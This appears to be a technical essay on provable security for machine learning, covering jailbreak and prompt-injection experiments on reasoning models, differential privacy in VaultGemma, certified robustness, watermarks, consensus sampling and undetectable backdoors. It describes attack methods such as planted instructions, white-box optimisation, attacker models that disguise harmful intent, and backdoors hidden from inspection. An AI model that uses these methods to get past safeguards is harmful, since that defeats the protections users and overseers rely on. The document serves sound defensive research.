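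A defender who moves last can still fail if it has too little computing power. Ball and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that filters with less computing power than the model they guard cannot in general catch every harmful prompt.

### Experiments with reasoning models

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss present the active defence as formal evidence for an observation that Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues made about language models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Zaremba and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They varied how much the models reasoned and how much effort the attacker made, without training the models to resist the attacks.

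In one set of tests, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. One attack filled the passage with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. Another used a language model that revised its attempt after each failure, up to 25 times. A third had white-box access and optimised the numerical vectors that represent the passage inside the model. The first attack's success rate tended to zero at every level of attacker effort as the model reasoned for longer. The white-box attack also became less effective in nearly all the tasks, but with enough unrestricted vectors it succeeded almost every time at the levels of reasoning tested.

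Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. At each level they continued until they had 20 prompts that made the model violate its policies. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
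| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly doubled the number of attempts, which equals about one bit of security, and the number was nearly the same at the middle three levels. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. Like other measurements of attack effort, these results are for particular attackers, and Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that more effective attacks may exist.

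Longer reasoning made little difference when the rules were ambiguous. When the request was for harmful information, the attacking language model usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. For instance, it turned a request for help with hiding suicide plans online into a general question about privacy tools. The automated grader counted the answer as a success for the attacker, although it may not have broken the target model's policy. In the proof, by contrast, every answer is either valid or invalid.

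The attacker can also interfere with the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because it had become stuck in unproductive loops. The active defender in the proof has neither weakness because it follows a fixed procedure for a set number of steps.

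Images were harder to defend against. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that these pictures fooled the model 46% of the time, and that the most reasoning Zaremba and colleagues tried reduced this only to 39%.

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't protect a model from an attack if the model misperceives the image. They compared three vision-language models with different amounts of training against altered images. Each model had to describe a picture containing an insulting sentence, while a white-box attacker altered the picture to make the model repeat the sentence. An instruction to ignore text in the picture made the most heavily trained model much harder to attack. The instruction made almost no difference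 to the less heavily trained model, and the attack on the model without this training succeeded sooner with the instruction. In a separate test, a larger reasoning model gained little from extra reasoning until they retrained the part that processes images.

The active defence in the proof does not depend on training in this way, because it ignores the trained model when it answers. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss acknowledge this difference and ask whether some task would force a robust defender to reuse what it had learned. They also cite a 2022 evaluation by Francesco Croce and colleagues of image classifiers that do extra computation on each input. None of the defences tested was more robust than a fixed model, and all needed more computation to run.

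Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the language experiments on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, with budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at the budget and added the word "Wait" if the model was about to stop early. As the budget grew from smallest to largest, the rate at which QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success at keeping a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Larger budgets hardly changed how the models handled harmful requests.

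Larger reasoning budgets greatly improve the defense against planted instructions, but they require much more computation. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 1.5 attempts on average against the smallest budget and 4 against the largest. The attacker's work would therefore less than triple while the defender's reasoning budget grew 160-fold. In the generative task of Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, the defender's extra computation grows only slightly faster than the square root of the attacker's budget.

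The result reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the forbidden text appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even when the final answer was safe. By this measure, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew, because each extra token is another chance to reveal something forbidden. Whether this does harm depends on the attacker's aim. A model may repeat a planted instruction only to reject it, but a password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer omits it. Hiding the reasoning does not always help, because some models can call outside tools while they reason, so a planted instruction can cause a harmful action before the final answer.

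## Guarantees of this form that learned systems already have

Researchers have proved several guarantees about learned systems that hold against every adversary. Some hold even if the adversary has unlimited computing power. Most of the proofs rely on something the designer adds or chooses, such as random noise, a secret key, a program that checks answers, or a simple class of classifiers. They do not depend on what a large network learned.

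### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and publishes it. An attacker might study the model to find out whether Alice's record was in the data. *Differential privacy* limits how much anyone can learn this way. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper, define it for any randomised procedure $M$ that takes a dataset and releases a result. The result can be a single number or an entire trained model. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one person's record, and every set $S$ of possible results,

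$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

The probability is over the random choices of $M$ alone. The designer picks $\varepsilon$, and a smaller value gives more privacy.

The formula limits how far an attacker's beliefs can move. Whatever result the hospital releases, it is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with Alice's record as without it. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who starts with an even guess about her membership can therefore end with a probability of at most

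$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

At $\varepsilon=1$ this is about 73%, and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is 52.5%. An attacker who initially put the chance at 1% could reach 2.7% at $\varepsilon=1$.

The simplest private procedure adds noise to a count. Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of its 10,000 patients both smoke and have lung disease. One patient's record changes the true count by at most 1. The hospital adds a random number $z$ from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$. Shifting this distribution by 1 changes its density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires. At $\varepsilon=1$, the probability that the published count is off by more than 7 is less than 1 in 1,000.

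The definition puts no limit on the attacker's computing power and needs no hardness assumption, because nothing the attacker computes from the result can increase the ratio between the two probabilities. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every record except Alice's. If the result is a trained model, the attacker can query it any number of times without weakening the guarantee, because the formula covers someone who reads all the weights. Further releases from the same data do weaken it, because their values of $\varepsilon$ add up.

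Unlike the other randomness in training, this noise still protects Alice once the weights are public. The attacker wants to learn a fact about the past, and cannot separate the effect of her record on the weights from the noise.

By cryptographic standards, raising the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 73% would be unacceptable. But the advantage cannot be negligible if the result is to be useful, as Wu (2021) explains in *Lecture 5*. Replacing all $n$ records one at a time changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{n\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/n$, this factor is close to 1, so the procedure gives almost the same results on any two datasets of that size, even if they have no record in common.

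The definition limits the ratio of the two probabilities because limiting their difference would not work. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) considers a procedure that, half of the time, publishes one randomly chosen record in full. Changing one of the $n$ records alters the probability of any result by at most $1/(2n)$, even though the procedure often exposes someone completely. A limit on the difference strict enough to exclude this procedure would also exclude every useful one. A limit on the ratio excludes it because a result that contains Alice's record is impossible without her record.

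Many practical systems use a weaker version that adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the formula. Vadhan insists that $\delta$ be negligible, because it can be read as the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole dataset.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. At each training step, the algorithm calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes, and adds Gaussian noise. The proof bounds each example's influence at each step and combines these bounds over all of training, so it holds for any network, whether or not the network learns anything.

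*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If we ignore $\delta$, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a particular sequence was in the training data can become at most 88% sure.

The value of $\delta$ is large for this amount of training data. The data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, so $\delta$ is close to one divided by the number of sequences. A procedure that published each sequence in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the stated parameters, yet it would expose one or two sequences on average. VaultGemma's training does not work like that, because an unlucky draw of Gaussian noise weakens the protection only gradually.

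The guarantee also applies to individual sequences, not to people or facts. The same document could enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If an attacker asks about $k$ copies together, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k$ times as large. With five copies, the limit on how sure an attacker who starts at even odds can become rises from 88% to 99.995%. After about a dozen copies, the $\delta$ term is so large that the bound no longer limits the attacker at all.

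Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million randomly sampled training passages and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8%. These results don't violate the guarantee, which is weakest for text that appears many times.

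Privacy also made the model less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Google's non-private Gemma 3 1B answered 40%, and GPT-2, a model from 2019, answered 6%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39%, Gemma 3 1B scored 61% and GPT-2 scored 48%. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap may instead come from VaultGemma's use of the data and methods of the older Gemma 2.

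The mathematical guarantee holds only if the software carries out the procedure correctly. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for NIST, describes several "privacy hazards" that arise when people put the definition into practice.

### The dispute over usefulness

Villa and colleagues, whose general security game for AI systems also covers confidentiality, argue that a model cannot protect every training example in this way and still be useful. Their argument uses a game in which the adversary supplies all but one of the training examples, plus two candidates for the last one. A coin toss decides which candidate is used. The adversary then sees the trained model and guesses which candidate it was. Let $a$ be the largest amount by which any efficient adversary's chance of guessing correctly exceeds one half.

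Suppose the training data are $n$ pictures of cats and dogs with correct labels, and somebody swaps the labels one picture at a time until every cat is a "dog" and every dog a "cat". Each swap can change the probability that the model calls a new cat picture "cat" by at most $2a$, or the adversary could detect the swap too often. After all $n$ swaps, a model that was right with probability $p$ has to be wrong with probability $p$, since the algorithm does not care which word goes with which animal. The total change is $2p-1$, which gives

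$$p\;\le\;\tfrac12+na .$$

If $a$ is negligible, the classifier does hardly better than tossing a coin.

The theorem is correct, but it only shows that $a$ cannot be much smaller than $1/n$. For a classifier that is right 99% of the time after training on 10,000 pictures, $a$ must be at least 0.000049. At that value, an adversary guesses correctly 50.005% of the time and has learned almost nothing about any picture. At $\varepsilon=1$, differential privacy allows $a$ to be as large as 0.23. The bound on $p$ is then more than 2,000, so it does not restrict $p$. Dwork and colleagues had already observed that any useful result must leak a non-negligible amount, so they measured privacy with a ratio.

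A system can still learn facts about a population because they do not depend on any one record. Vadhan describes a survey method from the 1960s in which each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with some probability above one half and otherwise gives the opposite answer. If that probability is 73%, the survey satisfies the definition at $\varepsilon=1$, and nobody can rely on any individual's answer. But the survey organiser knows how often people lie and can correct for it. With 10,000 respondents, the corrected figure is usually within about two percentage points of the truth. A classifier can likewise learn the difference between cats and dogs from thousands of pictures that each contribute very little.

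This also limits the privacy guarantee. If a study shows that smoking causes lung disease, an insurer that knows Alice smokes may raise her premium. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the insurer would have drawn the same conclusion if Alice had stayed out of the study.

Villa and colleagues have a stronger case when a model's usefulness depends on rare facts. Vadhan notes that differential privacy is unsuitable when the goal is to act on one individual, such as finding a candidate for a drug trial. In a launch post for VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurred in only one training sequence, but can usually provide a fact that occurred in many. A language model has to know many facts that occur in only one sequence, which may explain why VaultGemma fell so far behind on TriviaQA.

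A privately trained model may also make up what it failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had not seen, and asked it to write articles from their titles. A second model checked each claim. On articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training at $\varepsilon=8$, slightly below the 32.9% for GPT-J without the extra training. Privately trained models learned a fact only if it recurred several times. At $\varepsilon=8$, the formal limit allows an attacker who starts at even odds to become up to 99.97% certain, so the private training reduced accuracy while guaranteeing very little privacy.

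Villa and colleagues also object that differential privacy protects every record, although most training data are not confidential. They would rather remove confidential data before training, treat them separately, or keep them out of the model's answers. All of these require recognising confidential information, which they admit is another classification problem. Differential privacy avoids this problem by treating all records alike.

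### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority vote over noisy copies of an image withstands every sufficiently small change to the image. Suppose the system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value, and the network then chooses class $c$ with probability $p>\tfrac12$. The vote remains $c$ for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

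$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With pixel values between 0 and 1, $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius $R$ is about 1.16.

A change of length $r$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $r$. In the worst case, all the network's errors lie on the side the cloud moves towards. The probability of $c$ then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $r$ reaches $R$. No network with the same $p$ can do worse, so the proof uses no other information about the network. An earlier proof, by Lecuyer and colleagues, used differential privacy, with pixels in place of people's records.

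The guarantee covers attackers with unlimited computing power who know everything about the network. The probability comes from noise that the system draws after the attacker has chosen the image. In practice, the system must estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, which adds a small chance of error that more copies can reduce.

The guarantee is narrow, however. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer on 49% of ImageNet test images for changes of length up to 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over a typical image, alters each colour value by about a third of a brightness level out of 255. A sticker on a stop sign is far outside the limit. The guarantee is also only that the answer stays the same, and the original answer may be wrong.

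### Undetectable watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a company recognise text from its own language model. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, define a watermark as undetectable if no efficient adversary can distinguish the watermarked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage. The adversary may send both models any prompts, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies. The probability is over a secret key, so this definition has the standard cryptographic form.

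The construction treats text as a string of bits. The model gives a probability $p_i$ that the next bit is 1. An ordinary system draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if $u_i\le p_i$. The watermarked system writes the opening of each reply the same way. Once the opening contains enough randomness to be practically unique, the system instead computes each $u_i$ by applying a pseudorandom function to the key, the opening and the bit's position. Anyone with the key can recompute these numbers and check whether the 1s in a text tend to fall where $u_i$ is small.

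If the function were truly random, the watermarked replies would have the same distribution as ordinary ones, apart from the negligible chance that two openings coincide. An adversary who could tell the two models apart could therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one. The reduction works for any language model. It also implies that no efficient test could detect a loss of quality from the watermark, because such a test would tell the two models apart.

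The definition does not guarantee that the watermark is hard to remove. A user can remove it by paraphrasing the text, or avoid it by asking the model for one word at a time, since a single word carries too little randomness to hide a pattern. For the same reason, the company cannot watermark a reply that has only one likely wording, such as the first hundred digits of π.

### Models that prove their own answers

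For some tasks, a model can accompany each answer with a proof that a simple program checks. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) study this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Their checker, the verifier $V$, may exchange several messages with the model before it accepts or rejects. It must be *sound*, which means that for every input $x$ and every prover $P$,

$$\Pr[\,V\text{ accepts a wrong answer to }x\text{ from }P\,]\le s .$$

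The probability is over the verifier's coin tosses, and $s$ is small. "Every prover" includes the model itself, however it was trained and whatever its objective.

For example, a model might claim that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. Its proof could be the numbers $-1$ and 3, because $84\cdot(-1)+30\cdot 3=6$. The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, so none can be larger than 6. If the model claimed 3 instead, no proof would exist, since every sum of this form is a multiple of 6. In this example $s$ is zero.

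Amit and colleagues trained small networks to produce both the answer and the proof. They measure success by the probability that the model answers correctly and convinces the verifier on an input drawn from a fixed distribution $D$. Because this is an average over $D$, an attacker who chooses the input may be able to make the model fail to convince the verifier. However, the attacker can hardly ever make the verifier accept a false answer.

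Soundness comes entirely from the verifier. A model with random weights would be just as unlikely to get a wrong answer accepted, though it would almost never produce a valid proof. The method applies only to tasks with an exact definition of a correct answer and a way to check it.

### Classifiers that may abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser, 2020) lets the attacker submit any inputs, whether or not they resemble natural ones, and lets the classifier abstain when it is unsure. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) explains the idea with a simple rule. Suppose the correct labelling belongs to a known class $H$ of classifiers. For each new input, the system checks whether any two members of $H$ that fit the training examples disagree about the input. If so, it abstains. Otherwise, all the members that fit the examples agree, and the system gives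 their answer. This answer must be right because the correct labelling is one of those members.

This rule never gives a wrong answer, but the lecture's argument that it rarely abstains on natural inputs has a gap. Any two classifiers that fit enough examples agree on nearly all natural inputs, but the system can find a different pair that disagrees for each input. Suppose $H$ contains the classifier that labels everything 0 and, for each possible input, a classifier that labels only that input 1. If the correct label is always 0, then for any input outside the training set, the all-0 classifier and the one that labels only that input 1 both fit all the examples. They disagree on that input, so the system abstains on every new input.

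The original algorithm avoids this by examining a batch of test inputs together. It trains a classifier $h$, then searches $H$ for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch. It abstains on the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such classifier. Because the search includes the correct labelling, the inputs that $h$ still answers incorrectly make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch.

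Each round removes at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. Each rival disagrees with $h$ on about $d/n$ of natural inputs, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how complex the class $H$ is. The algorithm therefore abstains on at most about $d/(\varepsilon n)$ of natural inputs. Choosing $\varepsilon=\sqrt{d/n}$ makes this bound equal to the error rate, ignoring logarithmic factors.

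The guarantee holds against white-box attackers with unlimited computing power, and the probability comes from the random draw of the natural examples. The system may still decline to answer all of the attacker's inputs. The class $H$ must also contain the correct labelling and be simple enough for the available data. To reach 1% for both rates, the system needs about 10,000 examples per unit of $d$. The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least as large as its number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters would need more than 10 trillion labelled examples.

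### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), a later paper by Adam and Yael Kalai with Or Zamir, describes a way to combine several models that generate text, images or code when some of the models may be unsafe. The method doesn't require anyone to recognise a harmful output. It needs just the probability that each model gives to an output, which only a program can calculate.

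With two models, the method works as follows for a given prompt:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Compare the probabilities $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ that the two models give to $y$. Return $y$ with probability equal to the smaller of the two divided by their average.
3. If the output is rejected, start again. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

The chance of drawing $y$ in the first step is the average of $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$, so the chance of drawing and returning it in a given round is the smaller of the two. For any set $U$ of unsafe outputs, adding up over $U$ and over $R$ rounds gives

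$$\Pr[\text{output in }U]\;\le\;R\cdot\min\{\,p_1(U),\,p_2(U)\,\}.$$

The bound holds for every prompt and every set $U$, including sets that nobody can describe. The probability is over the randomness of the sampling. If one model writes programs with a hidden security flaw half the time, and the other writes those same programs with a total probability of $2^{-100}$, ten rounds of sampling produce a flawed program with probability below $2^{-96}$. The general version for $k$ models limits the risk to $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models.

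The models also have to overlap, or the method will usually abstain. Let $Z$ be the sum over all outputs of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. The method abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. With ten rounds, that is about 0.1% if $Z$ is one half, but 90% if $Z$ is 1%. Two good models can word the same answer in many different ways, so the overlap may be very small for long replies.

The bound is relative to the safer model on a given prompt, so it does not protect against a jailbreak that works on both models. Kalai, in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, suggests that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, in which case a bound ten times that large would be useless. The method is better suited to harms that a well-behaved model would almost never produce by accident, such as a secret message hidden in a picture. *Towards Provably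 Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes this control over risk as partial, and proposes a variant that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts in order to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

Unlike the guarantees that come from noise, a key or a checker, this one depends on at least one of the models having learned to behave safely. The algorithm carries a safe model's low risk over to the combined system, but it cannot establish that any of the models is safe. Kalai says other research will have to work out how to obtain a safe model.

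## Why the behaviour of learned models resists such definitions

Existing guarantees for learned systems do not cover the general behaviour of a trained model, such as whether a language model ever gives harmful help. There are five obstacles to such a guarantee, though each has at least a partial answer.

### Harm and exact winning conditions

It is easy to tell whether an attack on an image classifier has succeeded, because every picture has a correct label. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that language models have no single task to get wrong. An attacker wants a harmful reply, but people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Non-expert judges struggle to say whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

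Researchers usually have a second language model, the judge, decide whether a reply is harmful. This makes the test exact but easy to satisfy. Rando and colleagues note that a developer can run the same judge inside the system and block every reply it marks as harmful. The system is then perfectly safe by that test, although an attacker who can fool the judge still gets harmful replies.

Cryptographic games avoid this problem because the system lacks some of the information that decides who wins. In the forgery game for authentication codes, the receiver can't filter out forgeries by checking whether a message is new, because it doesn't know which messages the sender has tagged. In the encryption game, the result depends on the challenger's hidden coin toss. But whether a learned model's reply is harmful depends mostly on the conversation, which the system can see. Any fast program that could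 identify harmful replies could therefore run as a filter, and the developer would have little left to prove.

One answer is to replace harm with something narrower. Rando and colleagues recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems for researchers who want scientific understanding. A company can ask, for instance, whether an attacker can make a model reveal a password. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attacks, all from an AI attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacker learned from its failures, the attacks weren't independent trials, so we can't use the rule of three to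 conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 5,000 succeed. A filter also catches only the forms of a secret that its programmer thought of, so a simple one might miss a password spelled backwards.

Rando and colleagues also report the view that jailbreaks may be conceptually easier to prevent than image recognition errors, because a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour in all circumstances, while a classifier has to give every label in the right circumstances.

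But an exact winning condition is not enough to solve a problem. Researchers have always had one for attacks that make small changes to images, yet Rando and colleagues consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved after a decade.

### The missing reduction

To prove that attackers will fail, a cryptographer builds a hard problem into the system. A similar proof for a language model would need a hard problem in the weights, such as factoring a large number, whose solution any successful jailbreak would reveal. Ordinary training provides no place for such a problem because the weights come from data, and there is no known link between a prompt that gets past a refusal and the factors of a large number. Researchers have found reductions for artificial tasks whose inputs carry digital signatures, but in those tasks the signature scheme supplies the hard problem.

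Training also aims at the wrong quantity. It adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average of some measure of error $L$ over a distribution $D$:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta;x,y)\,].$$

An input that has probability $2^{-100}$ under $D$ contributes almost nothing to this average, even if the model handles it very badly. Testing on fresh data has the same weakness.

*Adversarial training* replaces the error on each example with the worst error in a set $N(x)$ of nearby inputs:

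$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}L(\theta;x',y)\Big].$$

This is closer to a security definition, but developers usually can't compute the maximum for a large network, so they use the worst input their own attack finds.

But AES has no reduction either. Nobody has proved that breaking it would solve an older problem. Cryptographers trust AES because its designers built it to resist the attacks they knew, and other experts have since failed to break it. *Another Look at Provable Security* criticises the belief that a theorem is the best or only reason to trust a system, and observes that the most successful cryptographers have constantly questioned assumptions and searched for new weaknesses.

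People could in principle come to trust a model in the same way and treat "nobody can jailbreak this model" as a hardness assumption. A short program can always store a jailbreak for a fixed model, so the assumption would have to be that nobody knows how to find one, as with collisions in an unkeyed hash function. It would also start with less support than the assumption that AES is secure, because the designers of AES chose each step to frustrate attackers, while no one chose the individual weights of a trained network.

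### No security parameter

AES users who want more security can switch from 128-bit to 256-bit keys. Trying every key then takes $2^{128}$ times as long, while encryption needs 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, or about 40% more work. No known setting has a comparable effect on a learned model, and even large measured improvements in safeguards have been equivalent to adding only a few bits to a key.

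Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, accept that a defence may rely on the attacker's limited computing power, but they distinguish cryptographic hardness from a demand for "a few days of GPU time". In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the complexity-theoretic sense. Trying every AES-128 key would take far more computation. A thousand GPUs that each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second complete about $2^{76}$ operations in a day. Even if each operation tested a key, they would try only one in $2^{52}$ of the keys.

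One candidate for a security parameter is the amount of computation a model uses when answering. A small increase defeats attackers in one constructed task, but experiments with real models have shown much smaller gains. Another candidate is the number of classifiers in the secret ensemble of Shi and colleagues. Adding classifiers shrinks the bound on the attacker's success exponentially, but only under a doubtful assumption.

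### Whether weak defences multiply

Cryptographers can turn a slightly hard problem into a very hard one, a technique called *hardness amplification*. Suppose a function $f$ is easy to compute, but every efficient algorithm fails to invert it on at least a fraction $\delta$ of random inputs. If $\delta$ is 1%, an attacker might still succeed 99% of the time, so $f$ gives little protection. The designer can instead use $k$ copies at once:

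$$F(x_1,\dots,x_k)=(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_k)).$$

An attacker now has to invert all $k$ copies. An attacker who works on each copy separately succeeds with probability at most $(1-\delta)^k$. For $\delta=1\%$, this falls below $2^{-128}$ at about 8,800 copies.

Attackers might do better by working on all the copies together, so this argument needs a proof. The standard proof, which goes back to Andrew Yao in the 1980s, is a reduction. Suppose an efficient algorithm $A$ inverts $F$ noticeably often. To invert a single value $y=f(x)$, the reduction puts $y$ in one of the $k$ positions, fills the others with values $f(x_j)$ for random $x_j$, and runs $A$. It repeats this many times for every position. Call $x$ *easy* if one such attempt has a noticeable chance of success. Except with small probability, $A$ inverts $F$ only when all $k$ inputs are easy. If more than $\delta/2$ of all inputs were not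 easy, a random list of $k$ inputs would be entirely easy with probability below $(1-\delta/2)^k$, which for large $k$ is too small to account for $A$'s success rate. At least a fraction $1-\delta/2$ of inputs must therefore be easy, and repeated attempts invert $f$ on nearly all of them. The reduction then fails on less than a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, which contradicts the assumption about $f$.

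The proof requires that the copies are independent and that anyone can generate new problems and check the answers. An attacker must also get past every layer of safeguards around a language model. But the layers examine the same conversation, so one trick may defeat several of them, and nobody can produce fresh, independent copies of a safeguard on demand. Even in cryptography, running many copies of some interactive protocols in parallel does not reduce a cheater's chance of success.

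Some AI safety researchers have hoped to multiply difficulty in another way, called *security amplification*. They measure a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, and look for a procedure that multiplies this difficulty with each use. In a 2016 proposal, many copies of a system share each task, and each copy sees only a small piece of the input. Suppose the system fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. A separate copy reads each word, and other copies see only abstract descriptions of how the words fit together. Sending the phrase no longer works, so the attacker has to get the copies to produce it themselves, even though they vary their wording at random. Developers would then train a faster model to imitate the whole group, and repeat the process with that model.

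The proposal has no proof, and its author later concluded that splitting up the input cannot work on its own. It addresses only the weaknesses of the original system, while each round of training may add new ones. Some weaknesses might also survive any number of rounds. For example, a misleading argument could persuade the system and still seem sound when the copies examine an abstract account of why it was persuasive, and then an account of that examination. No later version would then be harder to attack than it is to find one such argument.

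In experiments, combining defences has added little protection. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combinations that protected image classifiers. One compared the classifier's answer on an image with its answers on a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. For handwritten digits, reducing the image to pure black and white raised the average size of the change the attacker needed from 1.38 to 3.86, while smoothing had little effect. Using both was not much stronger than reducing the colours alone. Another combination used three detectors from unrelated projects, and defeating all three took only slightly larger changes than defeating the best one.

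Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, examined the same question for language models. If two layers fail on the same set of prompts with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their failures have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

Two independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.6, they miss 6.4%.

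Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and ran a separate attack against each one. They compared which of 100 harmful requests got through each safeguard. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that. Much of the correlation arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence. Because each safeguard faced different prompts, these correlations can't go into the formula. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack, the attacks succeeded more often than the separate measurements predicted, in every comparison precise enough to detect a difference. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

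A second layer of defence can still help when it blocks something that the first lets through. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work by independent mechanisms, because an attacker then has to evade all of them at once. The seven safeguards came from different families, but one provided most of the protection. A guard model reduced the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second kind of attack that used far less computation got past it 19% of the time.

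### What inspection can establish

No method can confirm the security of every model by examining its weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. A robust classifier may therefore be indistinguishable from one in which every input has an adversarial example.

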